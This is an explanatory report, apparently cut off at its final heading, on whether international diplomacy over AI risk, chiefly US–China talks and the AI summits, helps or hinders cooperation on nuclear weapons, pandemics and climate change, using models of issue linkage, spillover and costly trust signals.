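# Does diplomacy on AI risk help or hinder cooperation on pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons?

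## What is AI diplomacy, and how could one tell whether it helps or hinders other cooperation?

AI diplomacy means talks between governments, or between experts close to them, about the risks of artificial intelligence and the rules for it. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By the end of 2026, the UN had a forum and a scientific panel on AI, and the United States and China had a dialogue on it.

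Governments also have to manage older dangers together, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and cooperation on all three has suffered lately. The last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, a few weeks after the United States left both the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. Talks on AI could help by giving rivals a working channel for communication and practice at keeping agreements. They could also do harm by taking up the limited time of leaders and foreign ministry experts.

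The main difficulty in telling whether AI diplomacy helps or hinders other cooperation is establishing cause and effect. Rivals tend to sign several agreements in the same year when their relations are improving, and to drop several at once when they are quarrelling. AI talks and nuclear talks can therefore progress or break down together without either influencing the other.

### Where governments discuss AI

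Most of the activity takes place in these venues:

- US–China talks, which the two presidents agreed to start in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University, and which became a regular dialogue on paper in September 2026.
- The AI summits, held at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), with the next in Geneva in June 2027, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports.
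- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members report each year on the evidence.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, which met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027.
- Talks on military AI, chiefly the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (The Hague 2023, Seoul 2024, A Coruña 2026) and the discussions of autonomous weapons that parties to a UN weapons convention have held in Geneva since 2014.

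Experts and former officials also hold unofficial dialogues, though they cannot commit their governments. Diplomats call these meetings "Track 2", or "Track 1.5" when serving officials join in a private capacity.

The venues differ a good deal in which states attend and what they will sign. In February 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) describes as non-binding. About two weeks earlier, neither had endorsed the A Coruña text on military AI. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements for that text soon after the A Coruña summit, compared with more than 60 for its predecessor from Seoul. The list of endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 and includes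 only three of the nine nuclear-armed states: France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom.

Attendance at the UN is broader and the commitments are lighter. Delegations from 163 countries came to the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) record in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part at working level, and the co-chairs of the scientific panel chose to make no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues also describe two groupings, each formed around one rival. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Such groupings may strengthen cooperation inside each camp,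 but they provide little evidence about cooperation between rivals.

The US–China talks bear most directly on the question. Officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024, but no official AI talks followed for more than two years, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced the current arrangement, which consists of a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announcement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI" for the same agreement. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue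 amid AI tensions* that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The American side has also limited how far the talks can go. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

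### How governments cooperate on nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change

Nuclear cooperation rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the treaty, five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may keep nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties agree not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. The parties review the treaty about every five years, and the five nuclear-weapon states also meet among themselves in the P5 process. The actual limits on arsenals came from treaties between Washington and Moscow, the last of which was New START. Governments also use confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and launch notifications, that make a rival's conduct easier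 to interpret without limiting its forces. Nuclear cooperation has to include rivals because they are the source of the danger. No government will cut its arsenal while its adversary builds, and a hotline only works if both sides use it.

The central body for pandemics is the WHO. Its International Health Regulations require nearly every country to report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. In 2025 its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, meant to improve the sharing of pathogen samples, vaccines and drugs. A separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. An outbreak can start anywhere, and the local government holds the early information that other countries need. If that government expects blame or trade bans from a rival, it has a reason to delay reporting.

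Nearly all states belong to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and meet every year. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own emissions target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years, but faces no penalty for missing one. China produces close to a third of the world's greenhouse gases and the United States a little over a tenth. Cuts elsewhere cannot make up for inaction by both, and each has long cited the other as a reason to hold back.

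### Four ways AI talks could relate to the rest

Carry-over is cooperation on one risk that exists, or is stronger, because of earlier cooperation on another. Much of the literature calls this "spillover". Two militaries might set up a communication line for AI incidents and later use it for missile warnings. Officials who have seen the other side keep its word on AI might risk sharing virus samples. Negotiators might also make agreement on one subject depend on agreement or conduct on another, which is called issue linkage, for example by trading a concession on AI for one on something else.

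Crowding out happens when work on one risk loses attention, staff or money to work on another. An arms control specialist who moves to the AI desk no longer works on missiles, and each new summit takes up days of leaders' and staff time. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the AI talks go well, so a successful AI agreement is not evidence that other work was unharmed.

A dispute over one subject can also disrupt cooperation on others. In August 2022 the Chinese government suspended climate talks and several military channels with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, although nothing had gone wrong in the climate talks. Governments have many possible disputes over AI, from export controls on chips to cyberattacks, and the more subjects negotiators tie to AI, the more talks such a dispute could disrupt.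 But these disputes do not always prevent agreement. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two presidents still agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

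The remaining possibility is that AI talks have no effect on other cooperation, and that the two move together because both respond to changes in the overall relationship between states. There is decent reason to take this seriously for the United States and China. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi covered trade, narcotics, illegal immigration, online fraud, AI safety and Taiwan in a single meeting, all as parts of one "constructive" relationship. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Chinese officials treated the earlier AI dialogue similarly, as a pillar of the effort to stabilise relations, somewhat like the climate dialogues before it. If so, AI talks partly reflect how the two governments are getting on, and one would expect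 other signs of this to appear at about the same time.

More than one of these can be true at once. For example, AI talks might help nuclear diplomacy a little by opening a channel of communication, but also draw away some of the people who would have used it.

### Three tests

One test is timing, or whether the AI talks came before the cooperation they are thought to have influenced. It is easy to apply and can rule out carry-over, but passing it is weak evidence. The US–China statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons came six months after the Geneva round on AI, but so did many unrelated events. The test can also reveal influence in the other direction. China's commerce ministry announced that the AI dialogue of September 2026 took place inside the two countries' trade consultations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close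 communication* (2026), so in that case an existing trade channel helped the AI talks.

The overlap test is whether the same people, offices or texts appear in both the AI talks and the later cooperation. If the AI talks had an effect, there should be a link, such as a negotiator who moved between subjects, an office that handled both, or a definition that drafters copied from one text into the other. Applying the test requires knowing who took part. In Geneva in 2024, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American team consisted of technical experts led by a White House and a State Department official, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. By September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was also handling trade, led the American effort to set up the incident channel. So if Treasury officials are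 involved in a later agreement with China, the trade talks are at least as plausible a cause as the AI talks. The test can also miss a real effect, because trust between two officials may leave no trace in any document.

The most informative test is whether the later cooperation failed to appear where AI talks were absent. It is also the hardest to run, because it needs a fair comparison, either with the same two states in a period without AI talks or with a similar pair of states that never held any. The gap in US–China talks between May 2024 and 2026 is hard to use because it includes the trade confrontation of spring 2025, which could itself have prevented cooperation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang describes the two countries as emerging from the lowest point in their relationship in about half a century.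 The most useful cases are those where relations were warm but there were no AI talks, or where AI talks went on while relations were bad.

The same tests work for harm with small changes, as the table sets out.

| If the true relation is | Timing | Overlap | Absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry-over | AI talks come before the other cooperation | The same people, offices or wording appear in both | The other cooperation is missing or weaker without AI talks |
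| Crowding out | The other work shrinks after AI work grows | Staff, money or meeting time moves to AI | The other work holds up where AI took little |
| A spreading quarrel | A dispute over AI comes before the other talks stop | Officials cite the AI dispute, or had tied the talks to it | The other talks continue where there was no AI dispute |
| Common cause | No fixed order; both follow a change in relations | None needed | The other cooperation rises or falls anyway |

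An invented case shows how easily one can wrongly credit AI diplomacy with helping other cooperation. Norland and Sudland have been in a trade war for four years. In March Norland elects a president who promised to end it, and both governments tell their ministries to find something the leaders can sign in June. The technology ministries write a short agreement to warn each other of AI accidents. The health ministries bring back an agreement on sharing flu samples, which they finished before the trade war and then shelved. At the summit the leaders sign the AI agreement first and then the flu agreement, and newspapers in both capitals report that a breakthrough on AI has led to cooperation on health.

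The timing supports the newspapers' account less than it seems to, because the flu text is four years older than the AI talks. No official worked on both agreements, and neither text borrows from the other. In the same month, Norland also signs a flu agreement with Estland, another country it had fallen out with, although the two have never discussed AI. The election explains all of this cooperation. The AI talks would have contributed something beyond the thaw if the flu text had been stuck for years on when a country must raise the alarm, and the health ministries had resolved this by adopting the threshold that the AI negotiators wrote in April.

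The Washington summit of September 2026 similarly produced the AI incident channel, a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, and continued cooperation through a new Board of Trade, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The fact that these came from the same summit is not evidence that the AI talks led to the progress on military communications.

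Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, attributes part of the momentum for AI talks before the Beijing summit in May to the American company Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model whose cyberattack abilities alarmed Chinese officials. Because this cause is specific to AI and separate from the general thaw in relations, it makes the effects of the talks slightly easier to distinguish from those of better relations. The more the talks result from such shocks, the easier this becomes.

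## When does tying AI to other issues make agreement easier?

Issue linkage is easier to analyse than trust or habit because negotiators can tie AI to another subject deliberately. Linkage tends to help when two states each care most about a different part of the package and both have reason to keep every part. It can do damage when one part is a bad deal for one state, or a promise that one state will want to break.

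Much linkage is coercive. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger tried it on the Soviet Union, and they also got Japan to accept an unwelcome textile agreement by tying it to the return of Okinawa, then under American occupation. The Obama administration told Slovenia to take a prisoner from Guantánamo Bay if it wanted a meeting with the president, but no deal followed. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most of the well-known proposals, a government used its power in one area to get its way in another. They added a second motive from the economics of exchange, which is that two governments may link issues because both gain.

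### A package that both sides would sign

Suppose state A leads in AI and state B is quickly building up its nuclear forces. Under a proposed AI deal, each would tell the other about serious accidents with its models, a greater burden for A because A has more secrets to protect. Under a proposed nuclear deal, each would announce missile tests and new deployments, a greater burden for B. Zero stands for no agreement.

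| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI deal alone | −1 | +3 |
| Nuclear deal alone | +3 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |
| Both, plus a third issue worth −3 to A and 0 to B | −1 | +2 |

If the deals are negotiated separately, A rejects the AI deal and B rejects the nuclear deal. Together the two deals leave each state 2 better off, so both sign. B could instead buy A's consent to the AI deal with a payment worth between 1 and 3, but governments trade concessions more readily than cash, and few leaders would want to explain to voters why they were taking a rival's money.

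This works only because one deal favors A and the other favors B. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls this an "offsetting distributional pattern", meaning that the states put weight on different issues within one bargain. If the nuclear deal also cost A 1 and gave B 3, the package would leave A at −2, worse than either deal alone.

Sebenius showed in *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) that adding an issue can create or enlarge the room for agreement, but can also shrink or destroy it. In the last row of the table, the third issue destroys it. Suppose that issue is a climate pledge. A now gets −1 from the package and refuses, so B loses the 2 that it would have had. B would lose nothing by dropping the pledge, and doing so would save the other two deals. In practice, though, a third issue usually has a sponsor, such as a legislature or an ally,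 who will object to dropping it. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea came as a single package, and the United States refused to sign it largely because of the rules on deep-seabed mining, although it accepted much of the rest.

Real negotiators also have no table showing what each issue is worth to each side. Each side has a reason to overstate how much it loses by making a concession. Once B suspects that the package is worth 2 to A, B can keep adding small demands until little of that value is left. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that the early theorists of linkage already recognised that it raises the costs of negotiating.

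### A package that both sides would keep

Linkage can also help deter governments from breaking an agreement after they sign it. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied when firms that compete in several markets can sustain a price-fixing arrangement that would collapse if they competed in only one. Such an arrangement can hold because a firm that cheats in one market can lose the benefits of cooperation in all of them. *Linkage Politics* applies similar reasoning to states, which can respond to a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another.

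Let *g* be the one-off gain from cheating, and *c* the value of cooperation in each round. Let *δ* (delta) be the weight that a state puts on the next round compared with this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. A state that cheats gains *g* now and then loses *c* in every later round. Those losses are worth *c*(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) today, which adds up to *c*·*δ*/(1−*δ*). Cooperation therefore holds if

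*g* ≤ *c*·*δ*/(1−*δ*).

With *δ* = 0.7, the fraction is 2.33, so an agreement worth 1 per round can deter a state from cheating if the state would gain no more than 2.33 by doing so. Suppose the AI and nuclear agreements are each worth 1 per round, but a state would gain 3 by cheating on the AI agreement and only 1 by cheating on the nuclear one.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Future loss from cheating | Result |
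| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 3 | 2.33 | Fails |
| Nuclear alone | 1 | 2.33 | Holds |
| The two tied together | 4 | 4.67 | Both hold |
| Tied together, after the gain from cheating on AI rises to 4 | 5 | 4.67 | Both fail |

The gains from cheating add up because a state that expects to lose both agreements for cheating on one has reason to cheat on both. The nuclear agreement has 1.33 more deterrence than it needs and the AI agreement has 0.67 too little, so tying them lets the nuclear surplus cover the AI shortfall. But if cheating on AI becomes tempting enough, perhaps because a new training method makes secret work more valuable, both agreements collapse, including the nuclear one, which would have survived by itself.

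Tying helps only within a fairly narrow range of *δ*. Rearranging the condition gives *δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *c*). With the original gains, the AI agreement therefore needs a *δ* of at least 0.75, the nuclear agreement 0.5 and the tied pair 0.67. Above 0.75, both agreements hold separately and the tie adds nothing. Between 0.67 and 0.75, the tie saves the AI agreement, but between 0.5 and 0.67 it destroys a nuclear agreement that would otherwise have held. Other numbers would move these boundaries, but in general, tying a weak agreement to a sound one puts the sound one at risk.

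Companies do not face this danger. Bernheim and Whinston found that meeting in more markets never makes collusion harder, because firms can stop colluding in a market where it won't hold and continue in the others. Governments could likewise drop an AI agreement and keep the rest, provided they notice in time that it has become too tempting to break and have left themselves a way to separate it. A treaty clause or public vow that ending one agreement ends them all removes that option. AI seems a particularly bad subject for such a vow, since the gain from cheating can change within months and outsiders may not see the change.

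The simple model also assumes that each state knows when the other has cheated. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they cannot show what a data centre is computing. Suppose that in each round there is a 10% chance that one state wrongly concludes the other has cheated on AI and ends everything tied to the AI agreement. A nuclear agreement tied to AI would then have about a 59% chance of lasting five rounds, even if nobody cheated.

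### What the empirical studies found

For a long time, the evidence for linkage came mostly from successful treaties. That is a poor basis for judging a bargaining tactic, because failed talks usually leave no treaty to study. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) addressed this by searching diplomatic histories for failed attempts to form military alliances. The full data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power, 127 of which produced no alliance. Poast matched talks that included an offer of trade cooperation with otherwise similar talks that did not. Between 1860 and 1945, such an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have missed some offers in failed talks, and allowing for this reduces the effect to 23 points at most.

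Between 1815 and 1859, negotiations that included the same kind of offer were 51 percentage points less likely to end in agreement. This partly fits the bundle logic, because an offer can balance a package only if the other side values it, and European governments did not yet put much value on free-trade agreements. That logic doesn't explain why the offers would do harm, although sceptics of linkage have long argued that offering extras can look like weakness. Only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer, so the size of the effect in either period is quite uncertain.

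Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied the alliances of buffer states, which lie between two countries that are fighting or have recently fought. Allies have good reason to abandon such states, so these alliances are a hard test of whether linking issues makes agreements last. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded or occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their allies broke the terms less often. Trade may have given the allies something to lose. But governments may also add trade provisions mainly to alliances they already mean to honour, so the provisions may not be what made these alliances more reliable.

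The largest effects of linking issues come from farm trade negotiations. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001) examined 267 cases between 1970 and 1999 in which the United States pressed Japan (153 cases) or the European Union (114) to open its markets for particular farm products. It scored each negotiation from 0, for talks about agriculture alone, to 3, for packages that firmly bound farm and industrial issues together. Moving from 0 to 3 raised the predicted chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points for Japan and 41 for the EU. The most severe American threats had less effect, adding 38 points for Japan, mainly when its ruling party had a secure majority, and making no clear difference for the EU.

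Linking issues may make agreement easier by giving domestic groups a reason to lobby for concessions outside their own industry. Farmers lobby hard against imports, while manufacturers normally have no reason to care about rice or beef. In the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986–1994, governments agreed to treat all the subjects as a "single undertaking", so exporters of industrial goods could not get what they wanted unless the farm talks succeeded. In 1991, the head of the trade body released a draft that tied all the subjects together, and Japan's main business federation endorsed it and urged more flexibility on agriculture. Japan later gave up its ban on rice imports. The agenda at a 1998 meeting of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC also covered many sectors, but each country could set its own pace. Businesses mostly stayed silent, and Japan refused even a small concession on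 fish. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, concludes that institutions matter because they make the link credible.

Most of the top scores in these figures come from the Uruguay Round, so anything else unusual about that round could account for some of the effect. The dozens of products negotiated in it are also not really independent cases. Still, the contrast with APEC is useful for thinking about AI. The summits between Trump and Xi put AI, trade and narcotics on one agenda, but no rule requires agreements on these issues to pass together, so the summits look more like APEC than like the Uruguay Round. It is also unclear who would fill the role of Japan's exporters. A package that included chip sales would have industry support, but one that combined AI incident reports with missile notifications would probably have very little.

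The record from climate talks is less encouraging. Jepsen (2013), in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, traced 25 linkages through the talks that produced the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Copenhagen Accord. Linkage made package deals possible only where the parties could gain from trading, there was leadership, and the parties accepted the process as legitimate. Even then it added unnecessary burdens to the negotiations.

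Most of these samples consist of allies or would-be allies. Only the climate talks regularly included rivals, and none of the agreements concerned AI. There is decent evidence that linkage *can* help, but little evidence about how often it would help the United States and China.

### Where AI overlaps with other dangers

The issues discussed so far had nothing in common except that someone wanted to trade them. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, calls this tactical linkage and distinguishes it from substantive linkage, in which governments join issues because they have come to believe the problems themselves are connected. Haas attributes this belief largely to new knowledge, which changes what governments think an issue consists of. A tactical link lasts only as long as the trade suits both sides, but a substantive link should last longer because ending the cooperation would leave each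 government with a problem it still wants to solve.

Haas thought negotiators could also package issues too early, and gave the Law of the Sea as an example, arguing that its subjects had little in common except the ocean. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this argument and rejects it, and it is debatable whether governments could have settled shipping, fishing and drilling in separate treaties. But the worry applies fairly well to AI. A single negotiation on chatbots for children, autonomous weapons and export controls on chips may combine issues that have little in common except the label "AI".

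The clearest overlap is with nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders and releases nuclear weapons. If a military uses AI to interpret radar warnings, a software error could contribute to a nuclear launch. A rule that humans must make launch decisions covers both AI and nuclear weapons, and neither side has to make a concession elsewhere to get it. Other parts of nuclear diplomacy, such as limits on the number of warheads, have little to do with AI, so linking them to AI would be a trade like the one in the first table.

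Biological risks also differ in how closely they are tied to AI. An attacker could use an AI model to design a dangerous pathogen and then buy the DNA to make it from a company, so safeguards on either the model or the company are worth more if the other has them too. Shared knowledge could matter a lot here, because governments that have tested models together and agree on how much they help an attacker have a reason to discuss laboratory controls as well. Reporting natural outbreaks quickly and sharing vaccines mostly raise other problems. AI might help detect an outbreak, but governments would still fear blame and trade bans if they reported it.

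States could add climate change to an AI deal only as a trade. Although data centres use a lot of electricity, governments can agree on AI incidents without agreeing on emissions, and vice versa. The states would need opposite priorities, as in the first example, so that each could give way on the issue that matters less to it. This looks unlikely at the moment. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and its current government would probably see a climate pledge as a loss. Unless Beijing offered something substantial in return, adding climate to an AI deal would be like adding the third issue in the table.

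## Can talks about AI build trust and habits that transfer to other subjects?

Talks on AI could help elsewhere even without the kind of bargain described above. Officials who work together regularly may take on further problems together, and a government that keeps its word on AI may seem a safer partner in general. There is decent evidence that institutions sometimes expand into new subjects and that actions that require sacrifice build trust. There is much less evidence for the effect AI diplomacy would need, which is that trust earned on one subject changes behaviour on a very different one.

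### Institutions that take on more work

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political scientist David Mitrany proposed building peace through international agencies for practical tasks instead of a world government. He hoped that cooperation on shared needs would eventually "make frontiers meaningless" (Rosenboim, *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, 2013). His pamphlet gave few practical details.

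Ernst Haas, who later distinguished tactical from substantive linkage, supplied a mechanism in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). Haas had studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries put those industries under a common authority, and called the process spillover. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, describe three forms of it, under names that later writers added:

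- Functional spillover occurs when governments cannot achieve their aim on one subject without cooperating on another. A common market in coal and steel, for example, needed common transport rules to work well.
- Political spillover occurs when officials, companies and unions find joint work useful and press their governments for more of it.
- Cultivated spillover occurs when the staff of a common institution, such as the European Commission, broker deals that also widen its role.

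AI talks could produce functional spillover if officials used an incident channel that covered military systems. They could hardly explain a fault in software that interprets radar warnings without discussing the warning system. But they might prefer to exclude military systems, and Niemann and Schmitter stress that functional pressure only works if the people involved find it compelling. AI talks meet the conditions for the other two forms of spillover even less well. European integration brought thousands of national officials into frequent contact, whereas American and Chinese officials have met on AI only occasionally. The two governments also have no joint AI staff who would gain from a larger remit.

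Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic, and predicted a European political community before the end of the Common Market's twelve-year transition period. Instead, in 1965–66 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, kept French ministers away from the Common Market's meetings and effectively paralysed it. By the mid-1970s Haas had declared the theory obsolete. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), he rejected, among other things, the assumption that governments would put ties with regional partners ahead of ties with outsiders. He relented somewhat in 2004, after other scholars had revised the theory.

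Even the revised theory fits AI diplomacy badly. According to Niemann and Schmitter, it presumes democracies with developed and diversified economies, and critics have called spillover a fair-weather process. Schmitter also described "spill-around", in which governments create a growing number of specialised bodies but keep control of all of them. The spread of AI summits, panels and dialogues since 2023 looks more like spill-around than like the growth of European institutions.

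### Trust built through costly steps

Rivals with no common institutions can still try to show that they mean well. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries them out even if the rival does not respond at once. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes larger steps, but it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963 when he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the previous autumn, so it is hard to know how much Kennedy's promise contributed to the treaty.

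A rival can learn more from some steps than from others. Andrew Kydd explained why in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), using a model in which each state is either trustworthy, meaning it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, or untrustworthy. A step builds trust only if an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take it than a trustworthy one, usually because it would give up more.

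Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is trustworthy. The rival then lets foreign experts visit an AI laboratory, which 90% of trustworthy states and 60% of untrustworthy ones would do. Of 100 such rivals, 40 would be trustworthy and 60 untrustworthy, and 36 from each group would allow the visit. So the visit should raise the government's estimate from 40% to 36 out of 72, or 50%. The table compares this with two other steps.

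| Step | Trustworthy states that would take it | Untrustworthy states that would take it | Chance of trustworthiness if the rival takes it | If the rival refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowing a laboratory visit | 90% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Letting inspectors monitor its largest data centres | 90% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Making a pledge that costs nothing | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | No state refuses |

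Refusing the laboratory visit damages trust more than allowing it builds trust. This gives governments a reason to attend talks even when they expect nothing from them, so attendance alone is weak evidence of good intentions.

However, *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a model in which a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public line, because a hostile state would have to accept losses to hide whatever contradicted that line.

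Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the US–China incident channel has no means of enforcement or verification. Joining it is therefore fairly close to making a pledge that requires no sacrifice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has suggested beginning with limited exchanges about incidents, partly based on public information, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). These exchanges would be useful practice, but an untrustworthy state could take part just as easily, so they would build less trust than promptly reporting an embarrassing accident that nobody else had noticed.

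### How large should the first step be?

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate Kydd's model with the following payoffs.

| Outcome | Worth to a trustworthy state | Worth to an untrustworthy state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats while the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the rival cheats | −1 | −1 |

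With these numbers, a trustworthy state should cooperate on an important matter only if it thinks its rival has at least a 0.5 chance of being trustworthy. The laboratory visit raises the state's estimate just enough to meet that threshold.

The stakes of the first step matter too. Let *t* be the chance that the rival is trustworthy, and let *a* be the stakes of the first step relative to those of the main issue. Assume that neither state will cooperate on the main issue with a rival that cheated on the first step. An untrustworthy state that cheats immediately has an expected gain of 2*at*. If it behaves well at first, it can expect *a*(2*t* − 1) from the first step and another 2*t* from cheating on the main issue. It does better to cheat immediately, and so reveal itself, if *a* is at least 2*t*. When *t* is below 0.5, a trustworthy state will risk the first step if *a* is no more than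 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

At *t* = 0.4, the first step must therefore matter between 0.8 and 4 times as much as the main issue. A minor AI agreement would be far too small to reveal how a state would behave over its nuclear forces. At *t* = 0.1, the range shrinks to 0.2–0.25 times. Kydd argues that trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. This holds in the model, but very distrustful states would have to judge the step's size with implausible precision.

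Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money. Cooperative first moves built trust, and trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time even at moderate stakes, including some where the model predicted they would always cooperate. *Price of Peace* (2020), which reports survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, gives another reason for caution. Costly signals polarised opinion because the Americans most likely to change their minds in response were those who needed reassurance least.

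### Does trust earned on one subject apply to another?

In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, a player who was trustworthy in the first round was also trustworthy in the second. Kydd makes much the same assumption about states, giving the example of a trade treaty that reassures two countries enough for them to sign a security treaty. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, objects that two states' goals may be compatible on one subject but not another. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several matters in the Western Hemisphere, although their goals on broader issues were largely compatible. Good conduct can also mislead, because a hostile state has a reason to behave well on the subjects its rival cares about most until it is strong enough to stop.

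Suppose, using the numbers from the earlier example, that inspections of data centres have raised the chance that the rival is trustworthy on AI from 0.40 to 0.86. The chance that it is trustworthy on nuclear weapons also began at 0.40. How that chance changes depends on how closely trustworthiness on AI and on nuclear weapons are correlated.

| Link between the subjects | Trustworthy on nuclear weapons, if trustworthy on AI | Trustworthy on nuclear weapons, if not trustworthy on AI | Nuclear trust after the AI inspections |
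| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 0.86 |
| Strong | 70% | 20% | 0.63 |
| Weak | 50% | 33% | 0.48 |
| None | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |

If the link is weak, even a very convincing step on AI leaves nuclear trust just short of the 0.5 needed for cooperation in the game above.

Nobody has measured whether trust and habits built in AI talks transfer to other subjects, but research in other areas suggests that such transfer is usually partial. In Marc Knez and Colin Camerer's laboratory games (2000), groups that had learned to coordinate in one game cooperated more in the next, mainly when the two games looked alike. A widely used model of trust at work, by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995), separates ability, which people judge task by task, from integrity, which they judge more generally. By that reasoning, a state that keeps a promise it badly wants to break reveals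 more about its conduct on other subjects than a state that proves good at testing AI models. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that states have several reputations for keeping agreements, which differ between types of treaty.

Realists, who hold that states must look after their own security because no higher authority will, doubt that trust contributes much to cooperation. On their view, governments cooperate only as long as their interests coincide. Some people who run AI dialogues describe them in similar terms. R. David Edelman, an American participant in talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Yoder and Haynes reply that a fully rational government could not simply ignore a costly signal, although their own subjects learned less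 from such signals than the model predicted.

Given the realist reply, the clearest overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, human control of nuclear launches, is hard to use as evidence of trust. Both governments would want that control even if neither trusted the other. Better evidence would be a nuclear concession that one government had long refused as too risky but made after AI talks, even though its interests had not changed.

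### Trust between leaders

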